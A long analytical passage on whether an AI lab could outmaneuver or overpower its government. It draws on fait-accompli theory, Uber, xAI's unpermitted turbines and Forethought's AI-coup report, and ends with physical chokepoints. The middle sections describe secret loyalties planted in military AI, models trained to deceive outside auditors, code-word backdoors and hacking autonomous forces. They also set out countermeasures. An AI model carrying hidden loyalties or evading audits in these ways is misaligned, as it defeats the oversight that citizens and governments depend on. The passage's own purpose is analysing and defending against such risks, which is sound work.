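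In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Daniel Altman compared two ways states gain land. A state using coercion threatens its neighbour until the neighbour gives up the territory. A state using a fait accompli occupies the territory, and the neighbour must decide whether to fight to get it back. According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), Altman counted 112 seizures by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, and found that states gained land by coercion much less often.

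Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, argues that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have continued, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). A state now more often takes a small region and then tries to avoid a war. This works if the loser doesn't think the region is worth fighting to win back. A company using the same tactic would do best with moves that look minor at the time.

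Slides on Altman's research from NSI (2018) advise countering faits accomplis through deterrence and reversal instead of defence. They warn that a clearly stated policy is not enough and recommend "tripwires", such as the Western troops in Cold War Berlin, whose presence meant an attack on the city would draw in their governments. For a regulator, the nearest equivalent might be a fine that builds up from the first day of a violation, even if officials don't notice the violation for a year.

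A company differs from a state that seizes land because it is subject to the courts and police of the government it defies, whereas no higher court can make a state return the land. The company keeps what it took only if officials decide not to use their powers or use them too late.

### Growing past a rule

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies that treat regulators in a similar way. The title refers to a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. The paper's main example is Uber, the ride-hailing company. Most cities limited the number of taxis and controlled fares, and Uber's business was legally doubtful in many of them.

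In San Francisco, its first city, Uber reportedly ignored an order from transport regulators to stop. It then cut fares, sometimes so far that it was in effect paying passengers to ride. This made little money but gave Uber many riders who would complain if a politician took the service away. Pollman and Barry quote Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, on why speed matters. Writing about the home-rental company Airbnb, Wong argued that by the time competitors have reacted and legislators have debated, passed and enforced a rule, the company is established and much of the public is on its side.

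By 2015 Uber had added almost 12,000 cars in New York in four years, while the city had added about 1,000 taxi licences in 75 years. That year the mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for a car, and sent users who pressed it to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

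New York stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars in 2018, but the cars already on the road stayed. In Paris, Uber kept its UberPop service running after a new law banned it, and paid drivers' fines. It suspended the service in July 2015, after police detained two of its executives. Officials who are reluctant to take a service away from the public can still put pressure on the people who run it.

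Pollman and Barry think this strategy suits well-funded companies with mass appeal, especially when they challenge state and local laws through politics instead of in court. A lab with a popular chatbot fits that description and could ask its users to oppose a rule that would restrict the chatbot. But an order to open an internal model to inspectors would take nothing away from users, so they would have little reason to protest.

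*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* also describes cases where popular support is a poor sign that a change in the law is good. Residents of one town may support a factory whose pollution flows downstream to other towns. People may also support a change without knowing what they are giving up. Both problems could arise with AI; for example, an accident could hurt people who had never used the product. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) is more favourable to such companies and argues that their conduct offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback.

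### When reversal becomes too expensive

A simple model shows why timing matters. Suppose a government undoes a company's move only while leaving it in place would do more harm than reversing it. Leaving it in place does 10 units of harm, in whatever units officials use to compare the two. Reversing it does 2 at first, because few people rely on it, and this harm doubles every six months as more customers do. The harm of reversal reaches 10 after about 14 months, and from then on the government leaves the move alone.

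These numbers are invented, but changing them shows what the result depends on.

| Assumption | The government's window closes after |
|---|---|
| Harm 10, reversal cost 2, doubling every six months | 14 months |
| The reversal cost doubles every three months instead | 7 months |
| The harm is 20 instead of 10 | 20 months |
| The harm starts at 10 and doubles every year | 28 months |
| The harm starts at 10 and doubles every six months | It never closes |

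Secrecy and litigation both reduce the time officials have to act. If a company hides its move for six months and then wins a three-month suspension in court, officials in the first example have five months left. But size doesn't protect the company if the harm grows as fast as the company does, as it probably would with a model that became more dangerous as more people used it.

Faster AI research wouldn't necessarily make the company indispensable much sooner, because hospitals and banks would still need time to buy each new version, test it and train their staff.

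The model also leaves out some of a government's reasons and options. Letting one company keep its gains encourages others to try, so a government may reverse a move to deter the next one, even if the reversal leaves it worse off. It can also choose something less disruptive than full reversal, such as a fine or New York's limit on new cars. And officials may not weigh the interests of the people who are harmed.

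### xAI's gas turbines

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, opened a data centre in South Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024. It ran as many as 35 gas turbines there without air-pollution permits, and applied for permits six months after the turbines started (Wittenberg, 2025, *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*). County officials said the turbines didn't need permits, although the federal Environmental Protection Agency had long held that they did, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

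In July 2025, about 13 months after the site opened, the county approved 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) criticized the decision for ignoring turbines that xAI was still running without a permit. The centre had opposed the permit, so it is not neutral, but its dates match Wittenberg's.

xAI then built a power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, for its Colossus 2 data centre. This time it had an official's word to rely on. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would be exempt, because each one sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The company installed at least 27 between August and December, according to a lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed in April 2026.

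On 30 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position, but held that the court didn't have to follow that position and that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

The ruling didn't shut the turbines down. As of early November, the judge had not decided whether xAI was liable or whether to grant a preliminary injunction, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. The company has said it will remove its 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, while it builds a permanent plant that has had a permit since March 2026. If nothing stops it sooner, by then it will have run turbines without permits at Southaven for almost two years.

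xAI will have used the electricity before it pays any fine. The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation and imposed the maximum, the fines for a year would total about $1.2 billion. That is probably a small part of the cost of the site, which is planned for about 860,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

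Unlike Uber, xAI had no large group of users to defend its actions, and many residents opposed it. Its most important support came from the government. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Colossus 2 supports crucial national security operations. On 19 October the judge allowed the department to join the case but did not let it end the case.

By 30 November the government was asking to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). The question is whether private citizens can pursue such a case over the federal government's objection (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits*). If an appeal court rules that they can't, an administration could protect a lab it values from citizen suits under laws the administration declines to enforce. Pollman and Barry point out that a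 credible promise not to enforce a law is as good for a company as a change in the law.

So far, acting first has given xAI electricity for its data centres much sooner than waiting for permits would have, but it hasn't changed the law. The case is good evidence that a company can gain a year or two this way when local regulators are accommodating. It doesn't show that xAI could have ignored an order to stop, because no court or agency had given it one.

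### Training on books

AI companies trained their models on copyrighted books without asking the authors, and courts only began ruling on this years later. Starting in 2021, Anthropic also downloaded more than seven million pirated books. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

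In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. The payment was less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors had valued the company a few days earlier.

The potential damages had been much greater than the final price. US law allows up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, or about $75 billion for the same books. Few companies would take that risk if they expected to pay the maximum, but a company that acts early can hope to settle once it has grown rich enough to pay.

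The settlement shows how difficult it would be to fully reverse unlawful training. An author cannot remove a book from a finished model, so a court would have to order the company to destroy the model or retrain it. Damages are easier to order and leave the company with its lead. The settlement doesn't show that a company can break the law and keep the result, though, because Judge Alsup found the training itself lawful.

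### Weights that nobody can recall

Once enough people have copied a model's published weights, the company can't practically reverse the release. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate.

Officials could still fine a company for publishing weights, and could stop large cloud providers from running the model. This would matter more for the largest models, which few people have the chips to run. It would do little about copies abroad.

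A company could defeat a ban on distributing a model by releasing it openly. But the government would then have a copy too, and the company would lose its exclusive access to the model, along with the capability lead that was supposed to make the company powerful.

### Governments that need their suppliers

A company can also become hard to overrule without breaking any rules, if enough important customers come to depend on it. Cotra fears that the police and the armed forces could become dependent in this way, and milder forms of dependence already exist.

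In a March 2026 CNBC interview, quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, US defence undersecretary Emil Michael said the Pentagon had realised it was "dependent on this one provider". He was referring to Anthropic, which had refused to accept the Pentagon's contract terms on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Michael complained that a supplier could impose its policy preferences in the middle of a military operation. His remark suggests that officials had not fully understood their dependence until the dispute began.

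Reason also suggests that the Trump administration became less hostile after Anthropic reported that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at exploiting security holes and offered to help the government defend against cyberattacks. Dean Ball, who wrote the first draft of the administration's AI policy agenda, told Reason that Trump avoids fights with people who can hit back. This is one observer's interpretation, and Anthropic had also won a ruling in federal court, which could explain the softer approach equally well.

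Economic dependence is broader. AI-related spending accounted for around 38% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, according to a St. Louis Fed analysis that Futurism reports, though some economists dispute the figure. One reason for caution is that the United States imports much of its data centre equipment, and imports don't add to domestic output.

The 38% is a share of growth, not of the whole economy. If the economy grew by 2.5% in a year, that share would be just under one percentage point. Losing it would hurt a president before an election, but the economy would still function. The money also comes from many companies, so an order to inspect one lab's model would put very little of that growth at risk, whereas halting all data-centre construction would threaten most of it.

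The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) why this kind of dependence influences governments even when no company makes a threat. In a market economy, private businesses decide how much to invest and how many people to employ. Voters blame the government when investment is too low, but officials can't order businesses to invest more and have to offer inducements instead. Officials therefore consider the needs of business before a lobbyist asks, which gives business what Lindblom called a "privileged position".

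On this view, a lab might never need to argue against an inspection rule, because officials who feared losing investment would not propose it. This influence would be hard to detect because it involves no campaign donations or meetings to investigate.

American companies lost many fights over environmental and consumer protection between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, even though the country depended on their investment. David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) argues that business has less political influence when the public feels confident about the economy. An AI-driven boom could therefore make voters more willing to support regulating the AI industry.

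Lindblom was also writing about business as a whole. A single lab has much less protection if its competitors can take over its customers and investment plans. That protection depends on how much the government would lose by switching to the next best supplier.

### Buying from several suppliers

At present the government would lose fairly little by losing access to one company. The leading labs are close together, and the best open-weight models are only a few months behind. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon during the Anthropic dispute, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he shared Anthropic's "red lines". Reason notes that OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon didn't have to persuade Anthropic if a competitor would accept terms Anthropic had refused.

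A second supplier helps only if the government can switch to it quickly. Officials would have to run both systems and train staff on both, which costs more than using one. They could also ask for a copy of the weights on government machines, so the model would keep working if the company withdrew its service. In the invented example above, halving the initial cost of reversal would keep the window open for 20 months instead of 14.

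Buying from several suppliers would work less well if all of them refused the same request. It would fail in the case that worries Cotra, where one lab's research has sped up so much that the second-best model is no substitute.

### Provoking the state

Becoming indispensable is also risky for the company. A government that expects the difficulty of controlling an AI company to keep doubling has a reason to act early, even if the company has done nothing wrong yet. The Pentagon responded to its dependence on Anthropic by labelling the company a threat to its supply chain, although a judge ruled against the label.

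Nationalisation is the most drastic option. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned that AI companies that take people's jobs and refuse to help the military will provoke it, though he has an interest in the argument because Palantir sells to the military. Altman said it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, but that this didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory". Futurism quotes both men.

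States can use a fait accompli too. Scholars often cite Egypt's sudden nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 as an example, according to War on the Rocks. The company that ran the canal was important to world trade, but its main asset was on Egyptian territory, and Egypt took control before anyone could stop it.

A lab would therefore want officials to notice their dependence on its models only after hospitals, banks and the armed forces had built their work around them. This is easier if the dependence grows through many separate contracts that no single official reviews together. It becomes much harder once the lab has refused the government something important, as Anthropic did, because the refusal gives officials a reason to look for a replacement.

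## Whether a company could defeat the state by force

A government that depends on a company may hesitate to give it orders, but it can still enforce them. Defeating the state is the fourth degree of outmaneuvering, and it would require the company to stop both the first officers sent to enforce an order and any reinforcements.

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes in detail how a company could defeat the state by force. It also covers coups by presidents and generals, so only some of its scenarios apply to a lab.

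### Four paths

Forethought describes four ways in which someone could seize power with military AI:

1. A flawed command structure. The armed forces replace soldiers with machines that obey one person, who then orders the machines to stage a coup.
2. Secret loyalties. The machines seem to obey their commanders, but the AI that runs them has a hidden disposition to serve someone else.
3. Hacking. Someone with much better cyber skills than everyone else disables some of the military's autonomous machines and takes control of others.
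4. A secret build-up. Someone uses AI to design and manufacture weapons before anyone can stop them.

| Path | Who could attempt it | What the state must have done first | What a company would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | A head of state or senior officer | Put autonomous forces under one person's orders | A place in the chain of command |
| Secret loyalties | Most likely a lab executive | Bought autonomous forces that the lab's AI runs or designed | A loyalty that survives years of testing |
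| Hacking | Anyone far ahead in cyber skills | Deployed autonomous forces widely | Weaknesses in many systems at once |
| Secret build-up | A head of state, an officer or a lab executive | Nothing | Factories, materials, sites, time and secrecy |

A company could attempt any of these except the first. But secret loyalties and hacking would give it an army only if the state had already handed much of its fighting to machines.

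Forethought illustrates the danger with a fictional character, Nathan Reeves. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development into a single project and appoints Reeves to lead it. He replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and orders them to make every later system secretly loyal to him. Security testing doesn't detect this loyalty, because no outside organisation has AI as good as the project's. The military buys drones, tanks and communication networks with the same hidden loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

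Reeves runs a government project, not a company. The state has removed his competitors, and the military is his natural customer. A private lab would have to reach the same position while competing with rivals for the same buyers. The story is better evidence against putting all AI research into one government project than for the claim that a company could overthrow the state.

In Forethought's company scenario, an AI lab automates its research, replaces all its employees and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of small drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital.

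### Why small forces have won

An attacker can take power without outgunning the whole army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some involving very few soldiers. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These coups succeeded because the rest of the armed forces stayed out.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, one of the Forethought report's three writers, explains why the rest of the army stays out of a coup, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight their own colleagues, so each wants to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that they already have the army's support, and occupy enough important buildings to be believed. If nobody objects,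 the announcement starts to look true. Most of the army may dislike the new rulers, but no unit knows that the others feel the same.

Davidson thinks a military's AI systems could behave in a similar way. If 10% of them were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% could be enough for the plot to succeed.

The historical cases are weaker evidence about companies, because those plotters were soldiers and other units could easily believe that the rest of the army had joined them. A chief executive who announced that he had taken over the country would look more like an invader, and soldiers who hesitate to fire on one another would have less reason not to fire on his forces. Forethought also notes that military coups are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be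 loyal too.

Foreign governments can also reverse a coup. Forethought's examples include Gabon, where 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in the 1960s, but French troops restored him to power within days.

Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has tried to overthrow its own government. He says this is because manufacturers need trained soldiers to use their weapons, and because several competing companies supply each military, so they would have to conspire. Advanced AI could remove both obstacles if weapons no longer needed crews and one lab's AI designed most of them. An American fruit company helped arrange a coup in Central America, and the East India Company had its own army, but both acted abroad against much weaker states. Yevgeny Prigozhin already commanded an experienced private army when he marched on Moscow in 2023, but he gave up before reaching it.

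A company might also influence soldiers without owning any weapons. Forethought describes an army whose officers rely on a single AI system for strategic advice. Someone who controlled that system could make every copy tell officers at the same moment that a coup had broad support. In Forethought's example, the plotters are officers who hack the system, but the company that supplied it might not need to. A coup would still require some troops to move, and officers could telephone one another to check what they had been told. A second AI adviser from a different supplier would also expose the deception.

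### Building an army in secret

Building up its own forces is the only route open to a company regardless of what the military buys, and the main objection is the physical production this requires. AI can do the design work inside a data centre, but an army also needs factories, raw materials, test sites and storage for finished weapons. Suppliers and power companies would notice the orders and the electricity demand. Forethought accepts that nobody could hide a private army today, and that the authorities would stop it while it was still far too weak to challenge a national military.

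Forethought replies that AI could make developing and producing weapons much faster and less visible. A single project's AI could do more thinking about weapons in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Robots could then make the weapons, so there would be no workers to report it.

But research is only part of a weapons programme, which can't finish faster than its slowest physical step allows. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme needs four years of research and two years to build factories and produce the weapons. If AI made the research 100 times faster, the programme would still take a little over two years. To finish in a few months, the company would also have to make construction and production much faster.

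General-purpose robots could shorten those steps if the company had enough of them. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 an hour once production scales up. Cheap robot labour therefore requires a large robot industry, which the company would first have to build using factories, suppliers and sites that other people can see.

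A company wouldn't necessarily have to hide that industry. It could openly build factories for lawful products and secretly convert them to make weapons only when the government challenged it. This version is more plausible because officials would find it hard to restrict a successful business over what its factories might one day make. Forethought therefore recommends that governments supervise factories according to what they could produce, whatever their owners intend. Officials would have years to introduce this supervision while the factories were being built.

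The conversion would also take time. A plant that made 1,000 machines a day would need 100 days to make 100,000. Meanwhile the state would have its existing forces, many of them at sea or at bases abroad, where an attack on the capital wouldn't reach them. Foreign governments would have strong reasons to watch a company that was arming itself, and to warn Washington or act on their own.

Davidson considered a similar case on the podcast AXRP, in which a president uses exclusive access to superhuman AI to build new weapons in a few automated factories. He found it unclear whether this would work, and said it depended on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence. A company would be worse placed, since a president could disguise the factories as a military research project.

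### Secret loyalties in systems the state buys

A company that could plant a secret loyalty to itself in the military's systems would not need to build its own army, because the state would pay for the weapons. The company would first have to put the loyalty into an internal model, which would then pass it on to later models. Those models, or the contractors using them, would design the military's systems, and the loyalty would have to survive in the finished weapons.

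Davidson thinks it might be very hard for one lab to make sure it could control all of a future military's AI systems, because he expects there to be hundreds of specialised systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment. Contractors might have people or other AI systems review the designs, and the military already looks for foreign attempts to seize control of its systems.

The company could also be caught long afterwards. Someone might test an old copy of the model with a method that didn't exist when the company trained it. Records of the training data might survive, and employees might examine the model with better tools than outside customers have. A president who openly demands that military AI obey him doesn't take this risk, so Davidson thinks a company faces a much harder technical problem.

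Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested another deterrent. A company that can train a model to hide its goals should worry that the model is hiding goals from the company too. An executive who was 95% sure of the model's loyalty would be accepting a 5% chance of handing the country to an AI with its own aims. Davidson replied that the company could keep some tests private, so that the model would learn to deceive outside auditors but not its maker. He also expected companies to sell their models widely despite some risk that the models had hidden goals. But he agreed that a plotter would want to get its AI into the military faster than its rivals, and that a company worried about losing control of the AI might hesitate.

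Automated research would weaken some of these protections. Forethought wrote in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, partly because of the technical work involved. If AI systems did that work, an executive might need no human accomplices. In September 2026 Anthropic found that all of its research still had a human in the loop, so staff there would have some chance of noticing a secret loyalty.

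The military might also be unable to check the AI it had bought. If one lab's AI were far better than any other, only that lab would have the expertise to inspect it, and nobody could trust the lab's findings. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman compared the problem with finding flaws in ordinary software. Russia and China can't examine a copy of Windows and find every weakness that someone may have left in it. An AI model could likewise behave normally until it received a particular signal.

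Shulman said that in a future where the instruments of the state depend on AI, the US military should be wary of a supplier that could use a code word to make the armed forces stop working for the United States. He didn't think a company like Boeing would pose this danger, because a saboteur would gain much less from sabotaging an aircraft.

### Hacking autonomous forces

To hack the military's machines, a company would need a large lead in cyber skills at the time of the dispute, but it wouldn't need to have built the machines or planned the attack years earlier. If one lab's AI had designed most of the machines and reused the same software, as Forethought fears, a single weakness could affect many of them. A lab's first large advantage over the state would probably be in hacking, so this approach might become possible sooner than a build-up, provided the military had already automated.

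But the military could use advanced AI, including AI from rival labs if they were close behind, to find and fix the same weaknesses. It could also keep some forces under human control, with communications that don't depend on the hacked network. A company that disabled the machines but couldn't command them would only delay the military's response, because human soldiers could still move against it.

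### Dividing weapons orders between suppliers

Forethought recommends that militaries buy autonomous systems from several suppliers, so that no single company could corrupt enough of them to stage a coup. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different labs, because a lab whose models were used to design every supplier's weapons could still corrupt them all.

Davidson's argument suggests that buying from several suppliers isn't enough. If four suppliers each provided a quarter of the machines, a company that corrupted its share would control 25%, well above the 10% he thinks could be enough if the other machines stand by. The uncorrupted machines or human forces would have to intervene, so commanders need to decide beforehand who may order an intervention, and the machines need to be able to detect a coup when one begins.

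Forethought also proposes simpler protections. Different officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, or several people could have to approve any order to a large group. Weapons could have a remote off-switch that people operate and that doesn't rely on the AI's judgement. These measures would help against a president or a general as well as a company, but an off-switch that covered every weapon would attract hackers.

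### Auditing models

Questioning a model is not enough to check it for secret loyalties. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data, the code that produced both, and that code's change history. It also recommends that companies log how their own staff and AI systems use powerful models. Davidson adds that the people who train a model shouldn't see the tests others use to check it, since they could teach the model to pass.

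Auditing a system when the military buys it may be too late if the lab's internal models have been disloyal for several generations and have helped prepare the system for the audit. Auditors would have to start work inside the lab before it automated its research.

Weaker AI might still help to check stronger AI. Shulman pointed out that checking an argument can be easier than finding it, so an older model that the government trusts could cross-examine a newer one that it doesn't. He expected this to close only part of the gap.

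### AI that obeys the law over its maker

Another safeguard is to build AI that refuses to take part. Cotra proposes in Planned Obsolescence that models obey the law instead of the company. She also calls for internal controls that would make it difficult for a chief executive to secretly train the models to do otherwise.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops a general version of this idea for AI agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical review, the paper argues that such agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people the agents work for. It bases this on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Employees have a duty to obey the law even when their employer orders them to break it. Without that duty, employers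 could profit from crimes their staff committed for them.

Law-following AI would probably work better against a company's coup than a president's. Killing officials or breaking into military networks is a crime under any reading of the law, so an AI agent could easily recognise a company's coup as illegal. But Davidson notes that current law might allow military robots simply to follow the orders of the commander-in-chief. Such robots could therefore treat a president's coup as lawful until it was well advanced.

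Requiring AI to obey the law leaves gaps even in a company's case. Forethought notes that putting a secret loyalty into a model may not itself be illegal. An automated researcher that obeyed every law could then help build a successor that obeyed none, so Forethought wants a separate rule against secret loyalties. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that lawmakers wrote existing laws for people, and that some conduct is harmless when a person does it but harmful when an AI does it at superhuman speed or scale. Many legal rules also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine.

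Someone also has to decide what the law requires when officials disagree. If military AI simply followed the rulings of one committee, that committee could stage a coup. Forethought thinks the most reliable approach is to test models on very many difficult cases before deployment, although no set of tests would cover every case.

Shulman also wants AI forces to be able to reject illegal orders, as human soldiers have a duty to do. But a machine that refused to overthrow a democracy would offer little protection if someone could illegally reprogram it to obey. He thinks the machines must therefore resist such reprogramming, and that changing their rules should need broad support, such as a supermajority. This resistance could also make honest mistakes harder to correct, so the lawful procedure for changing the machines would have to work reliably.

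In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should verify that agents obey the law, even when instructed otherwise, before giving them government power. This verification has the same weakness as any other audit, because a secretly loyal model would behave lawfully while being tested. Law-following can therefore supplement audits but not replace them. It is also at an early stage. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step", and a 2025 workshop on the subject, whose proceedings were published in 2026, treated law-following AI as a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

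### How far away these conditions are

Armed forces still depend on people. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that drones were still largely remote-controlled. He expected combat to become too fast for human decisions, but thought the change would take decades. If he is right, a company that planted a secret loyalty in military machines or found a way to hack them would have few autonomous forces to command for a long time.

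Forethought expects a faster change because millions of AI researchers could produce new weapons quickly, and a rival country's progress could push a government to deploy them before testing them properly. Both forecasts are uncertain, and change may be faster than Scharre expects if AI research accelerates as sharply as some labs predict.

AI has advanced further than the armed forces have. OpenAI's models showed real offensive skill when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but Hugging Face is a commercial platform, not a military. No lab has reported an automated industry like the one in Forethought's company scenario. xAI may be the closest to heavy industry because its parent company, SpaceX, builds rockets and satellites, but that work still requires thousands of employees.

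## Power, chips, buildings and people: what the state can physically reach

People who doubt that a lab could outmaneuver its government usually point to things the government can physically reach. A lab's models run on chips, in buildings that need as much electricity as a city, and the people who direct the models live where the police can arrest them. A chokepoint is an input or place that a company can't do without and that the state can close without having better AI than the lab.

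The table lists a lab's main chokepoints. The speeds are rough estimates that assume officials already have a valid order and that whoever receives it complies.

| Chokepoint | Who can close it | How fast | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Utilities, grid operators, gas suppliers | Hours to days | Sites without their own power | Sites with generators and fuel |
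| Data-centre buildings | Police or federal agents | Hours per site | Everything in the building | The lab's other sites |
| New chips and spare parts | Chip makers and their suppliers | From the next delivery | Growth, and later repairs | Chips already installed |
| Cloud hosts and networks | Cloud and telecoms companies | Hours | Rented computing and customers' access | Chips the lab owns, and copies held elsewhere |
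| Executives and staff | Police and courts | Hours to days | Decisions, new projects and repairs | Automated work already under way |
| Bank accounts and capital | Banks, courts and market regulators | Days | Wages, rent and fundraising | Whatever suppliers provide on credit |

### Electricity

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2, near Memphis, as the largest AI data centre, with about 946 MW of power for its computing hardware. By November, a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic had overtaken it at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch reckons that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

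Texas already has a procedure for cutting power to customers of this size. Utility Dive reports that a state law, SB 6, requires large data centres on the main Texas grid to accept cuts when the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), has to shed demand. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, once ERCOT has used nearly all its other reserves, it can have a utility tell a large customer to switch to its own generators or use less power. The law is for grid emergencies and gives nobody the power to punish a lab, but it means utilities know how to make such cuts.

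A data centre can run on backup power for a time after losing the grid. On 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure took a power line out of service in Northern Virginia, and data centres there disconnected from the grid and switched to backup power. PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, says that 2,970 MW disconnected at first. This raised the voltage on the grid, and another 1,099 MW then disconnected. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, gives a total of about 3,800 MW and calls it the largest such transfer PJM has experienced.

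Backup generators often have enough fuel on site for a day or two, and officials could then stop deliveries. The Virginia event also suggests that an operator would want to cut a gigawatt site's power in steps. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports in its *Incident Review* that after a similar event in July 2024, operators had to take equipment out of service to bring voltages back to normal.

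### The Texas pause

Governments can also refuse to connect new sites to the grid. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited the projects' power and water use. Large customers were asking for 474 GW at the time, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centres accounted for about 90% of the requests, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026).

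The pause affected far fewer projects than those figures suggest. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) explains that it mostly applied to about 300 large projects. It didn't cover sites with their own power plants, sites using less than 75 MW, or the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso. ERCOT now had to check that projects were ready to build before it studied how much power they could have, instead of doing both at once, but it still expected to finish the study in April 2027. Data centres already running could continue operating.

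On 21 September Abbott extended the halt to state permits, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). The environmental agency still continued to approve some construction permits. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that two campaign groups noticed this in October, and that the agency shut down its automated filing system and asked for applications on paper.

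The agency resumed its normal reviews in mid-November, about eight weeks after the halt began. By then Abbott had lost his bid for re-election. The agency soon gave SpaceX an air permit for a planned $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised a moratorium until legislators write stricter rules.

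Texas got much more information from companies through the pause than through an earlier survey. *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, by Jacobs, reports that the state's utility commission had asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 answered. Abbott then said that projects that withheld information would get no connection, and ERCOT received answers from 93% of 465 projects. The two surveys went to different groups, but the difference is large enough to suggest that companies answer when a regulator can withhold something they need. Officials could use the same method to learn about a lab's internal models.

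### Sites that make their own power

Self-powered sites were exempt from the Texas pause, and developers are planning many more of them. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that data centres worldwide had 2 GW of on-site gas power running in March 2026 and about 114 GW planned. Almost 90% of the projects were in the United States. Michael Thomas, chief executive of the data firm Cleanview, counted 59 US data centres with plans to build their own power, totalling about 90 GW, or more than a quarter of all planned US capacity. Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid gas turbines at a single Texas campus (SemiAnalysis, 2026).

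Most of this on-site generating capacity doesn't exist yet. A site that has it can ignore the grid operator, but it still needs air permits and gas, which usually comes through a pipeline that someone else runs. A court can also order the turbines to stop. The NAACP has asked for such an order against xAI's turbines in Mississippi, which by its count total at least 495 MW, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). On-site power therefore makes cutting off power slower and more public, because officials have to go through a court or a gas supplier instead of a utility.

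### Buildings that a company can't hide or defend

Officials could easily find the buildings. Epoch tracks them from outside using satellite images, permit records, company statements, and sometimes drones or thermal cameras.

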